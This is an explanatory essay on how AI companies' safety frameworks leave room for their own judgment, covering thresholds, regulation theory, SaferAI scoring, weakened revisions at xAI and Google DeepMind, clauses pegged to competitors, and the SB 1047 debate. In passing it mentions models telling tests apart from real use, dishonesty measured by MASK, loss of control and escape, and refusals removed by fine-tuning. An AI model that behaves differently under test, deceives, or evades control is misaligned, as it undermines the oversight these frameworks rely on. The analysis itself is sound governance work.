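# Why AI companies' safety frameworks are flexible, and what is known about their effect

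## What is a safety framework, and what makes one flexible?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or it might speed up AI research beyond what anyone can manage. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

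Companies write these documents themselves and can rewrite them. Most of the documents also give the company discretion to decide whether, when or how a stated measure applies. Both make a framework flexible, and both are easiest to see by following one model through the process.

### From test to release

Suppose a company is about to train a model called Heron. It first works out how such a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers call this threat modelling. They start from an outcome, such as a deliberate epidemic, and work back to the tasks a model could help with. The company then uses this analysis to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted by METR, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the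 tools available in 2021. Heron's developer adopts a similar threshold.

Then it tests Heron. Biologists write questions and grade the answers. The company may also run an uplift trial, in which people without specialist training attempt parts of the work, some with the model and some without. The testers have to try hard to draw out everything Heron can do, because otherwise a dangerous model could look safe. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey deal with this.

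Suppose the novices who used Heron did somewhat better than the others. The wording gives no number for how much help counts as "meaningful", so somebody at the company has to decide. Several developers were in roughly this position in 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, reports that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

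Heron's maker has likewise made an if-then commitment that if a model reaches the threshold, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Some of these safeguards protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who steals them can run Heron without the company's controls. Others limit what ordinary users can get out of Heron by training it to refuse some requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out such measures for different stages of a model's life: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring while staff use the model internally, and protection against misuse after public release.

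The company must then make a harder judgment, which is whether the model is acceptable to release with its safeguards on. The Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains that frameworks typically set this as a further threshold after the capability threshold. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

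The company also chooses the baseline for measuring Heron's risk. It can compare Heron with a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does with 2021, or count only marginal risk, which is the risk Heron adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others carry on with weaker safeguards. It also warns that counting only marginal risk may allow "risk creep", in which each release is only slightly worse than what came before.

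If the company is satisfied, it releases Heron with a system card, which is a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Otherwise, it holds the model back. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contain conditions for stopping deployment and eight for stopping development. All twelve provide for changes to the framework.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence with a real model in the summer of 2026. It first said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding triggered stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier,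 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was also revising the framework. OpenAI had set the threshold itself, by the end of 2025 at the latest, and within a few weeks in 2026 it was both judging the model against it and redrafting the framework. OpenAI read the evidence strictly here, which counts in its favour, but a company could use the same freedom to read evidence leniently.

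### Who writes a rule, whether it binds, and how exact it is

"Self-written", "voluntary" and "flexible" mean different things, and a good deal of confusion about safety frameworks arises because people tend to use them interchangeably.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law is flexible because each company sets its own thresholds, and so decides the level at which a model counts as dangerous.

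A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no penalty enforces, but it can still be quite exact. Magic, which develops coding models, set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks in its policy. xAI also relies on benchmark scores, but its framework describes them as metrics the company "may utilize", so xAI is only loosely committed to acting on a precise number.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum of exactness, from a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, because somebody has to work out what they require in each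 case.

For AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules over time. They assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers apply the principles, because looser wording requires more supervision.

### Three types of rule

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the study of regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

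A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", names the measure that a firm must take, such as a specified test or security control. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to write and follow its own plan for managing a risk. In an earlier version of *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) wrote that this type of rule moves discretion over policy from the government regulator to the regulated firm.

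American meat processing is one of their examples. Since 1996, federal rules have required processors to find the points in production where they can control contamination, set their own limits for those points, and keep records. Government inspectors can review the plan and records and take their own samples. Massachusetts has a weaker rule for toxic chemicals. It requires firms that use large quantities to write a plan for using less, but carrying out the plan is voluntary, and the plans stay secret.

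Here is one duty, testing a model for help with biological weapons before release, in all three forms. The wordings are invented.

| Type of rule | The duty as written | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Before release, the developer shall run the regulator's set of biology questions, and a trial in which 60 people without laboratory training attempt listed tasks, half of them with the model. | Whether the company ran these tests, with that many people, before the release date. |
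| Performance-based | Before release, the developer shall establish, by tests of its choice, that the model raises a novice's success rate on the listed tasks by no more than five percentage points over internet search. | Whether the model stays under five points, provided the outsider has access to it and can repeat the measurement. |
| Management-based | The developer shall write, publish and follow a plan that states how it tests for help with biological weapons, what result counts as dangerous, and who decides on release. | Whether the plan exists, covers these points, and matches the company's records of what it did. |

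The prescriptive version is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to verify dates and participants. But a company could run every test on the list and still release a dangerous model if the list is old or misses the danger. Relying on any fixed test is also becoming riskier for a reason specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

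The performance-based version addresses what the public cares about, but nobody can let 30 novices try to make a real pathogen and count the successes. The listed tasks stand in for that test, so the score depends on how well they represent it and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

With the management-based version, an outsider can check whether the company followed its plan but can learn little about whether the plan was good. A company can comply fully even if it sets the threshold for a dangerous test result absurdly high. Two companies can also both comply while using tests so different that nobody can compare the results. A regulator can partly address this by requiring companies to get their plans approved in advance, but it then needs the expertise to judge them.

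According to Coglianese and Lazer, performance-based rules need an output that the government can measure at reasonable cost, and prescriptive rules need firms that work in similar ways with stable technology. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is such a case, because its uses are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules. For example, they say, banning racial variables in AI models would not end discrimination, since a model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes. They make an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted car brakes, which regulators can still put through the ordinary brake test.

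That argument is for a legal duty to plan, with legally required human oversight. A voluntary safety framework has the form of a management-based plan, but no regulator ordered it. The theory favors letting firms write their own plans because they usually know more than the government about their risks and how to control them. But Coglianese and Lazer add that firms lack the motivation to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know. They expect that firms will probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve the public unless a regulator can get them to take the public goal seriously and carry out their plans. Someone who defends voluntary frameworks by pointing to the companies' superior knowledge therefore still needs to explain what would motivate the companies to serve the public.

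### From promises to laws

The frameworks grew up alongside government efforts, in a short time:

- In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House that Schuett and colleagues describe.
- In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework.
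- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own, and METR counts four more that joined later.
- In 2025 California adopted Senate Bill 53, and the European Union published a Code of Practice to help developers meet the duties of its AI Act, including those on managing severe risks.
- In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported.

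The companies also influenced lawmakers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces binding rules in the EU, California and New York partly to the companies' published frameworks.

### What "effect" can mean

Whether any of this works depends on what one means by working, and there are three candidates.

Compliance is whether a company did what it promised. If Heron's maker promised to test before release whether Heron could help with biological weapons, and did so, it complied. Outsiders can sometimes check this from published documents, but often they can't. Bengio and colleagues say outside assessments are scarce because most frameworks are new, little information is public, and standardised external audits are lacking.

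Keeping a commitment doesn't show that the commitment changed what the company did. The company might have tested Heron anyway because its customers or staff wanted it to, in which case the promise had no effect even though the company kept it fully. Measuring the effect on conduct requires knowing the counterfactual, what would have happened without the commitment, which nobody can observe directly. A company can also break a commitment that did change its conduct. If it promised ten new measures and delivered six, it may still have changed far more than a rival that promised only what it was already doing.

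Coglianese and Lazer define a regulation's effectiveness as its impact on the social goal it serves, which for these frameworks is reducing harm. A company can change its conduct without reducing harm. Heron's new filters may be easy to get around, or the would-be attacker may use another company's model. Reductions in harm are also hard to measure, because the harms in question are rare and extreme. We would expect a year without an AI-assisted epidemic if the safeguards worked, but also if nobody had tried to cause one.

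## How much do the published frameworks leave to the company's judgment?

Most of the published frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the company, including whether to stop work on a dangerous model. The most detailed evidence for this comes from SaferAI, an organisation that advocates stricter risk management in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that METR surveyed on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

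### What the scores measure

The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and assigning responsibility. For each criterion, a researcher looked for particular elements in the text, such as a stated interval between tests, and gave a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two more researchers then checked the scores for consistency across companies.

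OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, came next with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%) and Naver (10%).

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best passage any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Here is the calculation with two invented companies and three equally weighted criteria.

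| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an executive responsible for risk | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| States a numerical limit on risk | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Commits to outside audits | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Neither company scores above 30%, but a framework combining the best parts of what each has already written would score 50%. That is still far below 100% because neither company does well on the second criterion.

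The peer ceiling, which combines the best score any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion, is 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already published each of the promises behind that figure, so it's hard for a company to argue that nobody could make them. But the ceiling may make the industry look better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. Such a company may find it easier to make an ambitious promise because it feels less pressure to carry it out. Taking the highest of twelve scores also favors any that a researcher gave too generously.

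The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in responsibility and oversight, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. The ceiling is only 39% for analysing risk and deciding how much to accept, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this may not exist yet.

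The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues took them from an earlier proposal, which three of them had helped to write and which draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Those industries developed their practices over decades, and the study describes its standard as aspirational. A score of 18% therefore means that a framework is far from what a nuclear regulator might expect, which is unsurprising for a kind of document that has existed only since 2023.

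The scoring is also designed to penalise discretion, so a low score doesn't independently prove that a company has kept too much of it. The quotations that Stelling and colleagues collected are better evidence, because readers can judge them without accepting the scale.

The scores are also based on documents, so a company with careful staff and a thin framework scores badly, while one that promises a lot and does little can score well. They depend on whether a framework includes a commitment, not on how good that commitment is.

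I wouldn't rely on the order of the companies in the middle of the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard with a broader scope, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

### Where the discretion sits

The simplest way a framework leaves room for judgment is through its wording. G42 will seek outside advice on its tests "as deemed appropriate", and Google DeepMind lists safeguards that its response to a dangerous capability "may include". Sometimes it is unclear whether "may" makes a step optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". This could mean that OpenAI is free to test at any stage, or that it doesn't have to test.

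The wording matters most where a company describes when it would stop, and no company scored above 50% on this. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reaches its Critical threshold without adequate safeguards, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. However, its threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a rival's might never reach it.

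Companies also keep discretion by leaving some safeguards to be decided later. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues read, OpenAI described in detail how it would protect the weights of a model at its High level but not at Critical, the level that Astra reached in September 2026. Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for its fourth safety level. Safeguards were weakest against loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The median score for these safeguards was 6%, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for its highest level of this risk.

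Some of this vagueness reflects gaps in the science. A company can't promise a specific safeguard against loss of control if researchers haven't found one that works. But the state of the science explains little of the difference in what companies say about protecting weights from theft, because they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on its security measures, including named encryption standards, and scored 74% on this point. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero.

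Companies also keep discretion by not saying how much risk is too much. A measurable risk tolerance needs both a size of harm and a probability, such as Stelling and colleagues' example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies provided both. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability. If its staff estimated that a model had a one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to such harm, OpenAI could either release the model or hold it back without contradicting its framework.

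The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared several frameworks with the European Code of Practice. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds mostly in words rather than numbers, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had chosen them.

Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for having a procedure for deciding whether to stop a release, but most don't give anyone independent the power to overrule the people in charge. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership decides, may accept the remaining risk, and can act without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees this, and the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision under the version that Stelling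 and colleagues scored.

Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Outside audits were a little more common. G42 promised one every year, and Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year but limited it to whether the company had followed its procedures.

### Two frameworks that changed in 2025

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work, which shows what a company's power to rewrite its promises can mean in practice.

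xAI's draft of February 2025 covered only future models, but its promises were fairly firm. If xAI learned of an imminent threat, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. If leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, it "would temporarily fully shut down" the system. xAI's August 2025 version kept the same list of steps and replaced "would" with "may". xAI's version of December 2025 had a new name, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and xAI's version of June 2026 kept that name.

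| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a dangerous system | "would" do so temporarily | "may" do so temporarily | "may" do so temporarily |
| Telling the authorities | "would immediately notify" law enforcement | "may notify" them if xAI finds it warranted | will send incident reports where the law requires them |
| Attacks on the safeguards by testers | will use internal and qualified external teams | no such promise about external teams | lists such attacks among methods it may use |
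| Numbers that decide on release | placeholders with examples | two fixed numbers | none in the rules on accepting risk |

The last row is an ambiguous example of a framework getting weaker. Stelling and colleagues write that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that xAI removed them in August. But those thresholds were only placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI wrote that it would set the real ones later. Some of the example values were strict. For a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, the example was 65%. GPT-4 had scored 82.2%, so to stay under the threshold, a model would have had to refuse or fail questions that this much older model could answer.

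In August xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states when asked neutrally. The first requirement is unusual among the frameworks in that an outsider with the questions could check it. The second is hard to take seriously as protection against losing control of a model, since one that lied 49% of the time would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raises another objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model with harmful aims of its own.

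In xAI's draft, safeguards were "adequate only if" the model stayed within the thresholds. In August, the company introduced actual numbers but loosened the requirement tied to them, writing that the need for certain safeguards "may depend on" benchmark results.

The June 2026 version of xAI's framework made some commitments firmer again. xAI now promises to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to release a model only if its risks are "determined to be acceptable". xAI decides this itself, by an overall judgment of the evidence. The new version does not restore the promise to shut down a dangerous system, and its firmest new wording on incidents covers reports that the law already requires.

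Google DeepMind made one threshold in its framework less specific in version 3.0, published in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it by "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the example figure and the dates, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

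The "e.g." meant that the old number was never a hard limit, but outsiders could tell from it roughly what Google DeepMind had in mind. If its models had made research two and a half times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, anyone who knew that could have asked why the threshold hadn't been met. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind can choose both the period for comparison and the size of the increase. A company can put a number on this, as OpenAI does in its framework, where the Critical threshold for self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

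Google DeepMind also revised other passages in ways that leave more to its judgment. It had written that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, but changed this to "may" do so "if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of the three internal councils that oversee the framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one and dropped their numerical benchmarks.

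Version 3.0 introduced an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind became the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for. But the broader coverage doesn't explain why the research benchmark was removed. Version 3.0 was still current in METR's December 2025 survey, so the benchmark had not returned by then.

Neither company gave reasons for the changes that Stelling and colleagues criticise. A weaker text doesn't prove that a company's practice is weaker. The company may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or tightened its internal rules while simplifying the public ones. But if it gives no reasons, outsiders can't distinguish these cases from a real weakening of its practice. Companies can explain such changes, as Anthropic did at length in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

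### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks let the company lower its safeguards because of a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on competitors are among the clearer ones.

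OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

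Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company adjust its recommended security levels if its model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote don't require it to announce the change or to stay ahead of the rival. I think Williams and colleagues are right that competitor comparisons predate version 3.0, though Stelling and colleagues treat them as new there. Williams and colleagues quote version 2.0, where Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones.

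There is a sensible reason for these clauses. If a rival has put the weights of an equally capable model on the internet, anyone can download them, so a company that spends heavily to guard its own copy protects the public very little. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitive, but they doubt that a company can know when it applies.

To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, a company has to establish that the other model is as dangerous as it seems, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. The danger is hard to assess because developers struggle to judge even their own models. Safeguards are hard to compare because companies keep some of them secret. The added risk depends on how attackers behave, since they might not know which model is the most permissive, might find it hard to switch,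 or might get more out of using two models together than either alone.

For some harms the reasoning hardly works. When a second company relaxes its safeguards against dangerous health advice, more people are exposed to that advice and more get hurt. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 2%.

Even careful companies could lower their standards together. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each model receives 1,000 requests a year for help with a weapon. Alder, Birch and Cedar have strong filters, and their models answer ten of these requests each. Dune's model answers 200. Together, the models give 230 dangerous answers a year.

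1. Alder confirms that Dune's filters are weak. It reasons that anyone it turns away can go to Dune, so it relaxes its own filters and announces the change. Its model now answers 150 requests, which is still fewer than Dune's.
2. Birch and Cedar face the same rival and have the same clause, so they do the same. The total is now 650.
3. Dune releases a new model that answers 300 requests. The other three check their clauses again and go up to 250 each, which brings the total to 1,050.

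Alder, Birch and Cedar stayed more protective than Dune at every step, but they now answer more dangerous requests than Dune did at the beginning. A promise to stay more protective than the worst company gives no protection if that company keeps getting worse.

The weak point is the reasoning in the first step, which is correct only if everyone Alder turned away went to Dune and got an answer there. If some of them would have given up, the changes at Alder, Birch and Cedar each created new danger. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should in principle prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met. Each company can also honestly find its own contribution small, because it measures that contribution against a level of risk that the others have already raised.

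Williams and colleagues describe a fast and a slow version of this. In the fast version, one company defects and the others all cut their safeguards at about the same time to keep up. The slow version is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned of. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also warn that a company that weakens a safeguard might increase its legal liability, since it could no longer claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

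The clauses allow companies to relax their safeguards, but Williams and colleagues don't report a case in which a company invoked one, and the conditions in OpenAI's clause would at least make its use public. Without such a clause, a company that keeps strict safeguards while its rivals drop theirs may lose customers without making the world much safer. That is a good argument for common minimum standards, but a weaker one for letting each company decide alone when the standards have fallen.

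### Learning and accountability

Stelling and colleagues don't conclude that companies should remove all this flexibility. They say vague wording and frequent revision may be appropriate when a framework's purpose is to help a company learn to manage risks that nobody fully understands. A company that binds itself to the wrong test may distort its assessment of the risk to keep its word.

A framework can also let outsiders hold the company to account, but only if they know in advance what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. I agree, although learning doesn't require all the discretion the companies have kept. Google DeepMind could have revised its research benchmark and published the reason, and xAI could learn from experience while promising to shut down a system that it believes is making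 a catastrophe more likely.

The wording matters more once a law penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, as California's does, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it "may" shut down a dangerous system and then leaves it running, it is hard to show that the company has broken a commitment.

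## What reasons do companies give for flexibility, and how strong are they?

AI companies give five main reasons for wanting flexible safety rules. They say that nobody can measure the risks well yet, that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, that companies sell different products, that detailed rules are expensive, and that different governments' rules conflict. Most of these reasons justify some discretion, but usually less than the companies have kept.

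Companies argued these points most openly in 2024, when California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to write and follow a safety and security protocol, be able to shut their models down, and accept outside audits. Such a protocol is in effect a safety framework, so in their letters on the bill the companies had to explain how much of their own practice they would accept as law.

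### Immature measurement and rapid change

AI developers have no record of past failures for the harms they worry about, whereas nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident partly from how often components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers' risk estimates are therefore mostly qualitative, and that the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. Developers also have to consider people who misuse a model on purpose, while risk management in aviation deals mainly with unintended failures. The Forum would therefore let companies amend their frameworks as they learn.

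In a July 2024 letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that applying it to a first product launch still revealed many ambiguities. It called such policies "wet clay" and warned that rules made too early could lock the industry into poor practices. It also said that a developer can't describe every test in reproducible detail before starting a training run that lasts several months.

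A Meta executive made the complaint more bluntly, accusing the bill's author of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In a letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), an industry coalition wanted California to wait until the federal standards agency NIST had finished its own work.

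In an August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that regulation was urgent because serious misuse might be only one to three years away, but that methods for reducing the risk were still changing quickly. It proposed adaptable regulation, such as a law that requires a safety process without prescribing what is in it. It thought prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

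In that letter, Anthropic said only that the change might come within two years, which would be by August 2026, so it hasn't broken a promise if it still wants flexible rules. But its estimate makes the argument easier to test. A company that says in late 2026 that the field is too young for detailed rules should be able to name the practices that remain unsettled.

Schuett and colleagues sort them by asking, for each safety practice, how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. Specific rules make sense when the risk and the remedy are both clear. They applied these questions to nine practices and reached quite different answers, five of which are below.

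| Practice | How specific a requirement should be for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them | Abstract | Experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Best practices don't exist, and developers know best how to draw out what their own models can do |
| Protecting model weights | In the middle | Controls depend on the details of each system, but security experts have drafted fairly prescriptive guidance |
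| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Established programmes that reward people for finding flaws already have norms |

Immature science is a sound reason for flexibility about capability thresholds and tests of dangerous capabilities. It is a much weaker reason for a company to be vague about what it will publish or how it will treat someone who reports a security flaw. Schuett and colleagues made these judgments in 2024, and some practices may have become more settled since.

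Schuett and colleagues want close supervision alongside broad principles, but companies tend to leave the supervision out. The regulator could see a company's evidence before a new model goes into use, correct inadequate practices, and perhaps even work permanently in the company's offices. They argue that it's much easier to judge whether a company's method is adequate than to write the method for it. The regulator, too, would have a great deal of discretion.

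Anthropic's July letter accepted the freedom but rejected most of the supervision. Under its proposal, the state would require companies to have a protocol but would "not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that a new agency would lack first-hand experience of building frontier models and might be wrong about what works. That is a fair worry about an agency that writes detailed rules, but it is less persuasive against one that asks companies to justify their own choices and can reject a poor justification.

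Rules don't always become more specific as an industry matures, although Anthropic expected them to. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But those regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out with more expertise than the industry they supervised.

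### Different products and business models

Some AI companies sell access to a model that stays on their own servers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and many more build products on a model that somebody else trained. A requirement written for one of these companies may make little sense for another. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason frameworks differ, saying that companies' approaches vary to suit the contexts in which they develop and deploy their models.

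In the debate over SB 1047, this was mostly an argument about control. The coalition behind the SIIA letter complained that the bill ignored the "AI value chain", the series of firms between the developer that trains a model and the person who uses it. It said developers could be liable for uses they couldn't control. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, made a similar but more general point that responsibility should reflect each actor's role and its ability to cause or prevent harm.

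Anthropic disagreed that developers have so little control. It wrote that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps against them, and that they might share liability even when somebody else misuses a model.

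That reasoning works best for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can also watch for misuse and cut off users. It's harder to apply to a company that publishes its model's weights. Understanding AI explained in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, or train it further on data they choose, and that this easily removes its refusals. Under the bill, SB 1047, Meta might therefore have had to certify that modified versions of its models were safe, even though it couldn't control the modifications. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. The AI Alliance objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that a developer can't do this once other people have downloaded the model.

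The only way to comply might have been not to publish the weights. Some of the bill's supporters replied that this was how it ought to work, because publishing a dangerous model is one of the decisions a safety law should govern. The AI Alliance takes it for granted that companies will publish weights, and asks for duties that such companies can meet. When a company can't meet a duty because of something it chose to do, whether to change the duty or the choice depends on how dangerous the model is and how much good its publication does. The AI Alliance thinks publication does a lot of good, and cites a joint statement that calls openness fundamental to safety and accountability.

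#### One duty, three companies

Three invented companies illustrate how much these differences matter for a duty to protect model weights from theft. Larch sells access to a model and keeps the weights to itself. Maple publishes its weights. Nettle sells a legal research tool that runs on someone else's model.

The duty applies in full to Larch. Someone who steals its weights can run the model without Larch's filters or monitoring, and Larch can't cut off their access by closing an account. Larch has to encrypt the weights, limit which employees can copy them, and watch for large data transfers. It has to start before training ends, because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing. If a cloud company runs a copy of the model for Larch's customers, that copy needs protection too.

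Maple needs the same protection as Larch until it publishes a model's weights, because it spends several weeks after training testing whether the model is safe to release. If somebody steals the weights during those weeks, and the tests then show that the model could help make a pathogen, Maple's decision not to publish comes too late. Maple needs this protection permanently for any model it decides to hold back. Once it publishes a model, guarding the weights is pointless because anyone can download them.

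Publishing weights leaves Maple with less work after release, but it makes the decision to release much harder. If Larch's filter fails, Larch can fix it the next day. Maple can't recall a model from people's computers, so before publishing one it has to find out what the model could do if someone trained the refusals out of it.

What Nettle has to protect depends on how it gets its model. If it sends its customers' questions to Larch's servers, it holds no weights and has only its access credentials to protect. If Larch has given it a copy to run on its own machines, Nettle has to protect that copy as carefully as Larch protects the original, even though Nettle has never trained a model, because the two are worth the same to a thief. If Nettle fine-tunes Maple's published model, only its additions are secret, and protecting them matters for safety only if they made the model more dangerous.

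| Company | What a thief could gain | The duty that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | A capable model without its controls | Protect the weights for as long as they exist |
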